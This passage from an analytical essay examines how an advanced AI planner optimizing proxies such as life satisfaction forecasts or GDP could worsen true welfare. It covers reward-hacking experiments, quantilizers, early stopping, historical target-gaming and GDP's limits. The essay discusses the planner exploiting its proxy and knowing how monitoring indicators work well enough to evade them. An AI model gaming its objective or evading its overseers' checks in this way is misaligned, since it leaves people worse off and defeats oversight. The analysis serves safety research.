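Even where the conditions for harm hold, the theorems about floors describe only where the process ends. Neth acknowledges that they don't establish how fast it gets there, because that would require assumptions about the route the planner takes. A plan could stop improving the country after five years or after five thousand. The timing matters because, in the table above, a world that stopped at the second stage would be close to the best one possible.

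Experiments give some idea of how common the problem is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained programs on small simulated tasks, such as finding a way across a grid, using proxies that blended the true reward with an unrelated one. As they increased the optimization pressure, the true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In their geometric explanation, the program can at first move in a direction that raises both the proxy and the true reward. When it reaches a limit on what it can do, it has to turn and follow that limit, and the new direction may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. This is less likely if the proxy is similar to the true reward and more likely as the pressure increases.

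The 19.3% figure should not be applied to societies, because it reflects the tasks and proxies that the researchers chose. It does count against the idea that a proxy must always fail. But a more capable planner would maximize a proxy further in the same number of years, so a proxy that had worked well for human governments might fail under that planner.

### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people should keep revising the proxy instead of setting it once. They define a feature's sensitivity as how much true value changes when the planner devotes slightly more resources to it. If the proxy always covers the most and least sensitive features while everything else stays fixed, the world converges on the best possible state, because the planner keeps moving resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

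Neth replies that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this remedy requires. To find the most sensitive feature, they would have to measure every feature and true value as well. Holding the other features fixed is also difficult if nobody can measure them. More indicators help only with features that somebody has thought of and can measure.

A less demanding version may still be useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing a proxy built from the features that currently matter most improves true value, as long as the changes are small and the planner does not waste resources. People then need to revise the proxy before the world has changed too much. The commission could therefore approve the plan five years at a time and reconsider its indicators at each stage. It would need to know which features mattered most each time, and the planner would have to change the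 country slowly enough for people to react.

### Stopping early

Neth suggests maximizing the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. He calls this "chill optimization". People would only have to tell whether true value was rising or falling, not measure it.

The commission may not have that ability, since its members needed indicators in the first place. Neth concedes that such judgements are hard even in ordinary cases, because harm may come late or have other causes, such as a natural disaster. People living under the plan might notice losses that no reviewer could have foreseen, which is another reason to proceed in stages. But a reviewer who has only a forecast cannot use this method before approving the plan, and the planner has finished searching for a high score by the time the plan is approved.

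Karwowski and colleagues found a way to decide when to stop training without observing the true reward. Their method requires an upper limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ, expressed as an angle between them. Training stops once the proxy is rising so slowly per change in behaviour that some true reward within that limit might be falling. In their experiments this prevented every decline in the true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task, because it often stopped when continuing would have been fine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise predicts that making a system optimize less strongly in general would reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to training systems not to plan far ahead, which need not hinder them over shorter periods.

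A commission deciding the future of a country might accept a loss of 44% to avoid ruin, but it would struggle to choose the angle, because someone would have to know how wrong the indicators could be about a society that nobody understands. If the true reward lies outside the assumed limit, the guarantee disappears, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no early stopping.

### Choosing at random among good options

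Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a different way to limit optimization pressure, called the quantilizer. It takes options from a source that people trust, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top few per cent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the case of an AI system that must make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

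A quantilizer cannot favour any single option too strongly. If it picks from the top 1%, it chooses each option at most 100 times as often as the trusted source would. In the junction with twenty switches, a maximizer is certain to choose the crash, because it scores highest on the proxy. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of all the settings, weighted equally, has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. This works even if nobody knows which setting is dangerous or notices when things start getting worse. This is why Cross and colleagues favour designs of this kind.

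The protection depends on disasters being rare in the trusted source. If the commission used plans that human officials might have written, it would have some basis for believing that disasters were rare, but it would give up most of what a more capable planner could offer. If it used the planner's own proposals, it would have no idea how many of them were disasters. If one in fifty were a disaster that scored well, the top 1% could consist entirely of disasters.

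## Historical cases of governing by numbers

The theorems concern planners that can push a measure to its limit. No government has had such a planner, but many have used numbers to manage things their leaders could not see, such as a distant war or a whole country's harvest. Their failures show what can go wrong long before a planner becomes superhuman.

### Why officials turn to numbers

The commission might rely on indicators even if its members privately doubted them. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to numbers mainly when others do not trust their judgement. A decision that follows from a published calculation looks less like favouritism, and an official can defend it without claiming special wisdom.

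Porter compares nineteenth-century French state engineers with the US Army Corps of Engineers. The French engineers came from elite schools and had secure careers. They calculated a great deal, but they could also simply present a decision as their expert opinion. The Corps had to defend its dams before Congress against railways, utilities and rival agencies, and this pressure led it to develop strict rules that grew into official cost-benefit analysis.

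A parliamentary commission would be much closer in position to the American engineers. Its members would have to justify their vote to fifty million people, and a forecast of 9.1 is easier to defend in public than a feeling that something is wrong with the plan. But weak authority does not explain every case. China's leaders in 1958 answered to no voters, and they used numbers because they could not inspect every field. The American command in Vietnam had both reasons to rely on numbers. It faced a sceptical public at home and was fighting a war without front lines.

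### Body counts in Vietnam

The war had no front lines, so the command could not measure progress by ground gained. Its strategy depended on reaching what planners called the crossover point, where the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south, would lose people faster than they could recruit them. The count of enemy dead therefore became a central measure of success. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reports that the army also favoured the ratio of enemy to American deaths and the amount of ammunition it used, while the air force counted flights and tons of bombs.

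Many generals did not believe the body count. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had run operations analysis at the command's headquarters, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 173 generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 64% replied. Of those who replied, 61% thought body counts were "often inflated" and 55% called the kill ratio misleading (Jones, 2026). According to MIT Technology Review, only 2% considered the body count a valid way to measure progress. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general who wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their posts.

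Filing false reports tampers with the body count. The count also gave soldiers a reason to kill civilians and report them as enemy dead, which is worse than inventing bodies. Dell and Querubin relate that in 1970 the army's general counsel examined whether the count encouraged troops to break the rules protecting civilians, and found "a certain inescapable logic" to the accusation.

Even an honest count of enemy dead in Vietnam would not have shown whether the enemy could replace its losses. In a conventional war, an army that loses many soldiers and stops attacking is usually in trouble. But according to a HistoryNet review of a book by the historian Gregory Daddis, the Americans in Vietnam could not tell whether the enemy had become too weak to fight or was waiting for a better moment.

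### Grading the hamlets

The war's other well-known measure, the Hamlet Evaluation System, was much more ambitious. The US mission introduced it in January 1967, at the request of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to track pacification, the effort to bring the rural population under the government's protection and control. Every month, each American district adviser graded every hamlet in the district. In the original version, the adviser gave grades from A to E on eighteen indicators, half about security and half about development, such as schooling and local government. The average became the hamlet's overall grade. Officials counted hamlets graded A, B or C as relatively secure and those graded D or E as contested, and put hamlets under Viet Cong control in a separate category.

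In early January 1968, the system classed 67.3% of South Vietnam's 17.2 million people as living in relatively secure areas. On 30 January, communist forces attacked cities and towns across the country in the Tet offensive. The CIA's *Pacification in the Wake of the Tet Offensive in South Vietnam* (1968) described a severe setback in most of the 44 provinces, with many of the gains since 1965 apparently wiped out in some areas. Yet by April the share of people in relatively secure areas had fallen only to 61%, according to The Press' *Control Of 1.1m Civilians Lost* (1968).

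That figure was based on counting people. Only 36% of hamlets were relatively secure, according to the same article. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, conceded that the communists controlled more of the countryside than the population figures reflected. A more serious problem was that the grades described only current conditions in each place, so they could not show that the enemy was preparing to attack the cities.

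The army had already commissioned a check of the system. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) compared advisers' grades with the judgements of other observers, using interviews that began five months before Tet. Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound", that it tracked security trends fairly reliably and that advisers were not inflating their grades. The grades for development were less reliable. But the study had tested only whether observers agreed with each other. Pool and colleagues wrote that it was impossible to prove whether the grades measured pacification itself, because nobody had an independent standard to compare them with. The commission could have the same problem if it hired ten forecasters and all of them predicted a life satisfaction score of 9.1. Their agreement would make the forecast more credible, but it would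 not show whether people who gave that score would have good lives.

A later version of the system fed the answers to 169 questions into an algorithm, which gave each hamlet a security score from 1 to 5. The air force used the scores, rounded to whole numbers, as one factor in deciding where to bomb. Dell and Querubin realized that rounding had created something close to an experiment, because hamlets just below and just above a cutoff were alike but aircraft bombed the ones below more often. Compared with no bombing, an average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points; the average chance was 38%. The worse security then lowered the next score, which made further bombing more likely.

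In this case the score may have described hamlets reasonably well, but officials used it to guide a policy that made insecure hamlets less secure. The falling scores then seemed to justify more of the same policy. A commission that reviewed its plan every five years could make the same mistake if it responded to a disappointing indicator by giving the planner more freedom.

### The McNamara fallacy

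The pollster Daniel Yankelovich named a general error after McNamara's methods and described it in four steps. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which Yankelovich considered fine as far as it went. They then ignore everything else or give it an arbitrary number, which he considered misleading. Next they assume that whatever is hard to measure cannot be very important, which he called blindness. Finally they conclude that it does not exist, which he called suicide. Stavrow's *The McNamara Fallacy* quotes the 1972 version of this description, and Stimpunks' *McNamara Fallacy* gives a shorter one from 1971.

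Unlike Goodhart's law, the McNamara fallacy does not require anyone to make the measure a target. A reviewer can commit it with honest statistics that nobody is trying to influence. It is also easy to commit by degrees. The designers of the hamlet system recognized that politics and schooling mattered and tried to grade both. But the grades put precise-looking figures on conditions that the advisers often understood poorly, and the headline percentage hid which parts were reliable.

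### Timber in the German forests

Timber yield is a far simpler measure than a hamlet grade, and managing forests by it worked for a long time. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how foresters in Prussia and Saxony began in the late eighteenth century to manage forests for state revenue from timber. They calculated the yield of a whole forest from the amount of timber in a standard tree of each size and age. To fit the forests to this calculation, they cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of the same age.

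Villagers lost out at once, because they had used the old forest for grazing, firewood, food and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the state's accounts. Timber production, which the foresters measured, stayed high for much longer. The first generation of spruce grew very well because it drew on rich soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The new forest did not replenish that soil, but the damage became obvious only after foresters had planted the second generation, about a century after the changes began. In some places production fell by 20% to 30%. Foresters later tried to repair the damage by putting up nesting boxes and introducing ant colonies.

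This omission ended differently from those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. In their model, unmeasured features only use up resources, so the planner can sacrifice them and keep the proxy high indefinitely. In the forest, the unmeasured undergrowth and soil life also supported the yield, so the damage eventually showed up in the indicator. That kind of dependence is useful to reviewers, but the delay is a problem. Every forecast in the commission's thirty-year plan could come true before a failure this slow became visible.

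### Harvest reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, China's leaders merged farms into huge communes and demanded an enormous increase in grain production. Local officials competed to report record harvests, partly because their superiors treated doubters as political enemies. The government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes for the year, but later put the true figure at about 200 million.

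The state used the reports to decide how much grain to take from the countryside. In 1959 the harvest fell to around 170 million tonnes, but the state collected more than a third of it and continued to export grain while villagers starved. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. The false reports contributed to the famine by hiding the shortage from the people who could have relieved it and by leading the state to demand grain that did not exist. Another cause was that the campaign had moved millions of farm workers into making steel and building dams.

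China's Great Leap Forward is the clearest case of tampering. Inspecting the fields did not always expose false reports, because some officials moved ripe rice from several plots into one to show visitors a miraculous crop. This resembles Christiano's worry that videos of the future could look fine after things have gone wrong. A warning from inside the government did not end the exaggeration either. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized it in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him. Demographers could estimate the famine's full death toll only after China held a census in 1982.

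### Waiting times in England

Targets in the English health service produced both gaming and apparent successes. From 2001 the government gave each local health organization, or trust, a star rating based largely on a few key targets. Managers of poorly rated trusts faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) presents evidence on three kinds of target.

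| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend no more than 4 hours in the department | Share over 4 hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals cancelled operations during the measured period or kept patients waiting in ambulances outside |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000; the worst reached nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of ambulance trusts "corrected" response times to under 8 minutes |
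| No patient waits over 12 months for a planned admission | Almost none did by March 2003, against 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Auditors found deliberate misreporting at 3 of the 41 trusts they checked in 2002 |

Pressure from the star ratings seems to have improved performance in England. Waiting times did not generally improve in the other three countries of the United Kingdom, which did not use the ratings. Ambulance services had had an 8-minute target since 1996, but their performance jumped only after the target began to count towards the ratings.

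Some of the reported improvement was not real. For 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. However, the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that the targets coincided with a smaller but real improvement. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported progress was genuine, because the government never systematically audited the data.

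In the worst case the paper describes, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The star ratings were also a poor measure of the quality of care. Another study found no relation between a hospital's stars and how well it treated adults in intensive care.

Some of these targets may nevertheless have saved lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), by the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, estimates that the four-hour limit shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. It attributes the lower mortality mainly to the shorter waits. If a reviewer had rejected the target because hospitals would game it, patients would have missed this benefit.

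Bevan and Hood point out that a minister who sees that a trust has met its target cannot tell which of four things has happened. The trust may be doing well in every respect, may have neglected whatever the target leaves out, may have met the target's wording while defeating its purpose, or may have falsified the data. To tell these apart, Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits, face-to-face inspections and some unpredictability about what inspectors will check.

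Bevan and Hood illustrate the need for unpredictable monitoring with the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. Researchers later applied a statistical method to old records and found that it would have identified him in 1988, ten years before the killings stopped. But Bevan and Hood think that if Shipman had known about the monitoring and its thresholds, he would have kept his numbers low enough to escape notice. An indicator that performs well on past data may therefore fail against someone who knows how it works, and a capable planner would probably know how the commission's indicators worked. Surprise inspections would help only where the inspectors could understand what they found.

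### In defence of measurement

Some historians blame measurement less for the failure in Vietnam. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that body counts were probably no more than 15% to 20% off at headquarters level, because artillery and bombing caused the largest share of the deaths, and assessments there were more careful than in small patrols. The generals' complaints could still be accurate, since many reports could have been false without greatly distorting the total. If the essay is right, better counting would not have made the strategy succeed.

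Daddis argues in *No Sure Victory* (2011) that the US Army in Vietnam gathered data on almost everything but lacked a clear strategy, so it could not tell which data mattered. Kinnard's survey gives this some support, since 68% of the generals thought the aims of the war had been unclear. Measurement also produced a good reason to doubt the strategy. In 1967 Alain Enthoven's analysts at the Pentagon used combat records to argue that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore keep its losses at a level it could replace, but the strategy continued.

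This defence is reasonable, but it does little to reassure the commission. An army can at least try to clarify confused aims, but the commission wants people to have good lives and cannot say exactly what that would mean in a society it does not understand. Daddis's argument is also compatible with the older criticism, since HistoryNet's review describes an army that tended to measure whatever was easy to measure, even when it was a poor sign of progress.

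### What the cases leave open

Historians and critics choose cases like these because they ended badly. A target that improves a vaccination programme seldom becomes the subject of a famous book, so these cases don't show how often governing by numbers fails. Case studies also rarely show what would have happened without the numbers. The commanders in Vietnam might have bombed just as heavily if they had counted nothing. England is unusual because it can be compared with its neighbours, and that comparison gave mixed results.

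In all four cases, people eventually recognized the failure from outcomes they already understood: civilians died, spruce trees grew poorly, villagers starved and patients went blind. None of the cases is a clear example of lost meaning. A tonne of grain meant the same thing before and after 1958, even when the reports were false, so demographers and officials could later correct the record.

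## National accounts and what GDP would show in an AI-transformed economy

GDP combines grain with haircuts, hospital care and software, so it has no natural unit in the way that a grain harvest can be measured in tonnes. The meaning of the commission's forecast of a ninefold rise in GDP therefore depends on how statisticians combine these goods and services.

### How statisticians calculate growth

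Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting the growth in each good's quantity by that good's share of total spending. "Real" means that a rise in prices alone does not count. In symbols, g = Σ(sᵢ × gᵢ), where g is real growth, sᵢ is good i's share of spending and gᵢ is the growth in its quantity. Suppose people spend 20% of their money on food and 80% on everything else. If the quantity of food grows by 5% and the quantity of everything else by 1%, real growth is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. Statisticians update the shares as spending changes and link each period's growth to the one before, which economists call chain-weighting.

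Spending shares are reasonable weights because prices reflect how much buyers value a little more of each good. But Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains that the total is reliably linked to welfare only if everyone has the same tastes and rich people divide their budgets among goods in the same proportions as poor people. In reality, a starving person spends a far larger share on basic food than a billionaire does. Simon Kuznets, who prepared early official estimates of US national income, warned in his 1934 report that readers often infer welfare from such figures regardless of the assumptions behind them (quoted in Prime Economics' *Origins of National Income*).

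### How closely GDP has followed welfare

GDP has nevertheless been a good guide to living standards so far. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, tested this with a measure that combines consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in a given country, without knowing whether they will be rich, overworked or dead at forty. The country's welfare score is the fraction of American consumption that would make life as a random American equally attractive to that person. In the simplest version of the calculation, expected lifetime utility is

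U = e × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2),

where e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure and σ² measures inequality in consumption. The logarithm means that extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. The constant ū determines how much a year of life is worth, and Jones and Klenow chose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American would be worth $6 million.

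Across 13 countries with detailed household surveys, GDP per person and welfare had a correlation of 0.98, but the median gap between them was about 35%. In 2005, French GDP per person was 67% of the American figure, but French welfare was 92%. The French lived about three years longer than Americans, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877, and had less inequality.

The next table gives results for other countries in 2007, from a rougher version of the calculation.

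| Country | GDP per person (US = 100) | Welfare (US = 100) | Life expectancy | Consumption as share of GDP | Hours worked per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 77.8 | 85% | 836 |
| Sweden | 79 | 91 | 80.9 | 70% | 807 |
| Norway | 113 | 81 | 80.4 | 46% | 780 |
| Singapore | 117 | 57 | 80.4 | 43% | 1,251 |
| South Africa | 17 | 4.5 | 51.0 | 80% | 636 |
| Botswana | 25 | 4.3 | 52.1 | 48% | 859 |

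Singapore had a higher GDP per person than the United States, but its residents worked long hours and consumed less than half of what the country produced. Norway was saving much of its oil income. AIDS had drastically shortened lives in Botswana and South Africa, and both countries were very unequal.

The correlation can be 0.98 despite such gaps because incomes differ by a factor of more than 64 among the 13 countries. This is encouraging for the commission, because even in Botswana, which has the widest gap in the table, income overstates welfare by a factor of less than six, and the plan's forecast is a ninefold rise. If the plan would make the country resemble a much richer version of some society that exists today, the forecast would be good evidence that people would be better off.

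Jones and Klenow's measure leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom, and it applies the same preferences to every country. Valuing an American's remaining life at $5 million or $7 million instead of $6 million would change the median gap to roughly 30% or 40%, but the general pattern holds at either value. GDP does not systematically overstate progress. In seven countries with suitable surveys, welfare grew by 3.1% a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, compared with 2.1% for income, mainly because people lived longer.

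The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends GDP by citing its correlations with other measures of well-being. Richer countries have lower infant mortality, and their people have more education and leisure and report higher life satisfaction. Some of this is causal, since wealth pays for hospitals and clean water. Cato also argues that when GDP mismeasures progress over time, it usually understates it, because price statistics miss many improvements in quality.

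Trammell accepts that the correlations are real. In his essay *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), he calls the long-run connection "just a brute empirical fact". It depends, for example, on how fast productivity has grown for recently invented goods compared with older ones, and that relationship may not hold in a future economy. In his 2026 essay he adds that the correlations hold between countries at a given time, and between different years or decades in one country. But the commission has to choose between futures with different technologies, and history offers little direct evidence about such choices because each country has followed only one path.

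### String quartets

Trammell and Jones (2026) illustrate the problem in *When GDP Misleads* by imagining an economy that at first produces only food. Food productivity and GDP both grow by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, for which productivity grows by only 1% a year. Food can do a person only so much good in a day, so as it becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on quartets. GDP growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending.

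| Share of spending on food | Share on quartets | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 75% | 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 25% | 75% | 2% |
| Close to 0% | Close to 100% | Close to 1% |

Over forty years, 5% growth multiplies GDP by seven, while 1% growth multiplies it by about one and a half. A country that never discovered quartets would therefore report far more growth. Yet people who have quartets are better off, because they could have kept spending everything on food and chose not to.

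Economists have long known that slow-growing services can hold back overall growth, an effect they call Baumol's cost disease. The example also shows that GDP can rank two possible histories in the wrong order. Trammell describes a version in which quartets take nothing away from food production. If people enjoy quartets for a few decades and then lose them, they have as much food as if they had never had quartets, but real GDP is lower. So two countries that started alike and now produce exactly the same things can report different growth, because measured growth depends partly on what each produced in between.

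GDP already includes quartets at their full market price, so omission does not explain this failure. This differs from the case in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which concerned proxies that ignore some valuable features.

This gives a planner that maximizes GDP a reason to keep people from having certain good things. Trammell observes that GDP would grow faster if a government banned string quartets. He makes the same point about natural beaches and historical artefacts, whose fixed supply might one day limit growth. A ban on renting them would remove them from the accounts and let GDP rise rapidly, though people would be worse off. If the commission had to choose between plans projected to produce ninefold and threefold growth, the threefold plan might be better because it introduced many new things whose supply grew slowly.

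Trammell's 2025 essay applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical economy where GDP grows by 2% a year until AI automates production and makes a second good possible. Productivity then grows by 30% a year for both goods. After 14 years, it starts doubling every year for the first good but stops growing for the second. By then people spend only 1/67 of their money on the first good, so GDP grows by 100% ÷ 67, or about 1.5% a year. That is slower than before automation, even though people are much better off. If nobody had invented the second good, GDP would be doubling every year.

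Jess Riedel objected in the comments that this result comes from the shape of people's preferences and would also occur with two old goods and no automation. Riedel therefore considers the past a reasonable guide, and expects advanced AI to bring rapid GDP growth as long as some people pursue goals without an upper limit, such as exploring other galaxies. Trammell also finds explosive growth plausible after full automation, because robots could build more robots. But fast growth would not make the commission's ranking reliable, because GDP could grow rapidly under every plan and still grow fastest under a worse one.

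### Inferring welfare from what people pay for safety

Trammell and Jones propose a complementary measure based on how much money people will give up to reduce their risk of death, rather than on real GDP. This trade-off reveals how much people value the rest of their lives, including any new goods, freedoms or clean air they expect to enjoy. Economists express it as the value of a statistical life (VSL), which they often estimate from the extra pay workers require for dangerous jobs.

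Let W be the utility a person expects from the rest of their life, and let m be the utility they would get from one more dollar. Dividing W by m converts the loss of that life into dollars, so

VSL = W ÷ m, which means that W = VSL × m.

If the VSL doubled while an extra dollar came to be worth half as much, lifetime utility would not have changed. Nobody can observe m directly, but interest rates give some indication of how fast it falls. Take someone who discounts future utility by 1% a year and can earn 5% interest. They will go on saving until they expect an extra dollar to be worth about 4% less to them each year. The growth of lifetime utility is therefore

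growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i,

where ρ is the rate at which people discount future utility and i is the interest rate. The formula works with ordinary dollar amounts, so it needs no price index and avoids the trouble with quartets.

In the United States, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Using a discount rate of 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, Trammell and Jones calculate that lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or roughly sevenfold over the period. Their other main estimate is about fivefold. The usual method, which assumes a fixed relationship between consumption and utility, gives only about a doubling.

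New goods could explain the difference. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes the paper's example of Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, who died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. More of the goods that existed in 1836 would not have saved him. Trammell and Jones suggest that AI benefits missed by GDP might likewise appear as a rise in the value of a statistical life (VSL).

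The estimates are fragile, however. If the right interest rate were four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the sevenfold estimate includes a decline of 0.5% a year since 1980. That decline may be an artefact, because Trammell and Jones joined estimates for 1940 to 1980 to a government figure for 2024. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell doubts that much can be learned from such a comparison, since different methods give very different values.

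The VSL can also rise without life getting better. It reflects how much better people consider life than death, so it might have grown because fewer people believe in heaven. A planner that maximized the VSL could score well by making people more afraid of dying. The commission would also have to vote before anyone in the reorganized country had made choices between money and risk, so it would again be relying on the planner's forecast. However, the VSL can reflect benefits nobody thought to list, which matters a great deal if the plan contains things that today's statisticians cannot name.

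### Ghost GDP

GDP can also rise without most people benefiting. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an imaginary memo from June 2028 that it presented as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, AI agents replace so many office workers that household spending collapses while GDP and profits rise. Hybrid Horizons' reply, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), which rejects the scenario, explains the memo's term "ghost GDP" as output that appears in the national accounts but does not circulate through the people who used to earn it. Share prices fell after the memo appeared, and Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo might have partly caused the fall.

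Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied that the memo rests on a misunderstanding of macroeconomic fundamentals, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Basic accounting gives this reply some support. GDP equals total spending on final goods by households, investors and governments, plus net exports. If households stop spending, GDP falls unless somebody else spends more. A lasting version of ghost GDP therefore needs other buyers, such as companies that keep building data centres or a few very rich owners. Brady (2026), writing in *Fortune*, described the scenario as one in which AI is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". Without such buyers, that combination could hardly last long, since companies have to sell their output to someone.

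GDP can grow for years while most people gain little. In Norway and Singapore, residents have consumed less than half of what their country produced, while governments and companies invested or saved much of the rest. Those savings and investments could benefit residents later, but a high GDP doesn't guarantee that they will. If a small group owned the machines that did nearly all the work, there could be mass poverty at the same level of GDP.

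Ghost GDP is easier to detect than the problem with quartets. The commission could ask for forecasts of the median household's consumption and the poorest tenth's share of income. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes a more ambitious test, based on who receives the gains, what they become able to do, what resources the economy uses up and whether people keep real control over their lives. By that standard, modest growth can be better than fast growth. But income shares are much easier to forecast than people's control over their lives, and a planner could satisfy a narrow test of distribution while neglecting the rest.

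### How much of AI the accounts record

Ghost GDP concerns a possible future, but economists already complain that today's accounts show too little of what AI produces. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated the size of the American AI sector as if it were a separate island that traded with the human economy. They used data centres' electricity consumption to estimate how many hours AI chips had run, then multiplied those hours by rental prices. They added an estimated margin on AI services and subtracted electricity and labour, which the island would have to import. The result was about $250 billion for 2025, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines.

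They then adjusted for quality. Between 2023 and 2025, the lowest price per unit of text for a given level of performance on standard tests fell by about 97% a year. But models wrote longer answers, so the effective price fell by about 94% a year. For training, the other half of the calculation, they used an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year.

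| Year | AI GDP in current dollars | AI GDP in 2023 dollars, adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $42 billion | $42 billion |
| 2024 | $102 billion | $1,132 billion |
| 2025 | $251 billion | $31,213 billion |

The middle column grows by about 145% a year and the last by about 2,600%. These figures describe productive capacity better than wealth. Taken literally, they would mean that the AI sector's output in 2025 was worth more than everything the United States produced in 2023, but nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. Trammell makes a similar point about valuing output at old prices. If the oceans turned into orange juice, people would be little richer for most purposes.

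Several features of the national accounts make the growth of AI hard to see in GDP. Businesses buy most AI as an input to other products, and GDP counts only final products to avoid double counting. Official price statistics don't fully reflect AI's rapid improvement, and falling prices offset much of the growth in quantity. Spending on AI is also spread across categories such as cloud computing, software and professional services. Revenue figures record no payment for free chatbots.

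Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American growth would have been about two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in AI had passed straight into final goods. They treat these figures as upper limits. Higher test scores may not make AI equally more useful, and they had to assume that companies divide computing power about equally between training models and running them. They do not conclude that official growth figures are badly wrong today, but they expect the problem to grow if AI replaces human labour, because human time would then no longer limit AI's effect on the economy. AI's output might also start to appear in GDP quite suddenly, once prices stop falling so fast.

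The planner's forecast of ninefold growth would depend on choices like these. For one sector over two years, defensible methods give annual growth rates of 145% and 2,600%. The uncertainty is large even for familiar products. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes research in which two MIT scholars used AI to read nearly a century of Sears mail-order catalogues. American consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990 when measured with existing price indexes, and 39-fold after the researchers adjusted for quality. A planner that could choose its own adjustments could therefore report much higher growth without falsifying any data. The commission could reduce this risk by having its own statisticians set the method beforehand, but they would still have to put a value on improvements in goods they did not understand.

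International accounting rules are changing slowly. Under the 2025 System of National Accounts, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in March 2025, countries should record data as an asset that organizations produce and show AI separately within software. The new system also gives more prominence to net measures, which subtract wear on equipment and the depletion of natural resources. GDP still excludes the value that users get from free services. Countries will need several years to implement the system.

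GDP-B (the "B" stands for benefits), a project led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, tries to measure that missing value. Brynjolfsson (2025) starts from the premise that GDP measures production, not well-being. Researchers ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product, such as a free online service, and use the answers to estimate what the product is worth to them. Someone who would want $500 to go without a free map service for a year gets at least that much value from it, even though they pay nothing.

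Trammell thinks perfect surveys of this kind would solve the usual problem of valuing new goods, but not the problem his examples reveal. In his 2025 example, the second good first appears at a price so high that nobody buys any, so there is no hidden benefit to measure, and growth still slows later. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* adds that GDP-B does not show who gains or whether the gains last. The surveys would also be little help to the commission in advance, because people cannot say how much they would accept to give up something they have never encountered and cannot imagine.

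*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that statistical agencies are unlikely to make errors large enough to hide growth of 30% a year. That is plausible as a claim about how accurately agencies will measure GDP, but in Trammell's examples GDP growth stays low even when statisticians record every price and quantity correctly.

He doubts that any single number could replace GDP. He would track energy consumption to see how quickly humanity is using up the universe's resources, and use an improved version of the VSL measure for living standards. He allows that GDP growth might remain a fair indicator of how fast the world feels like it is changing.

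## Composite indices and dashboards when a planner maximizes them

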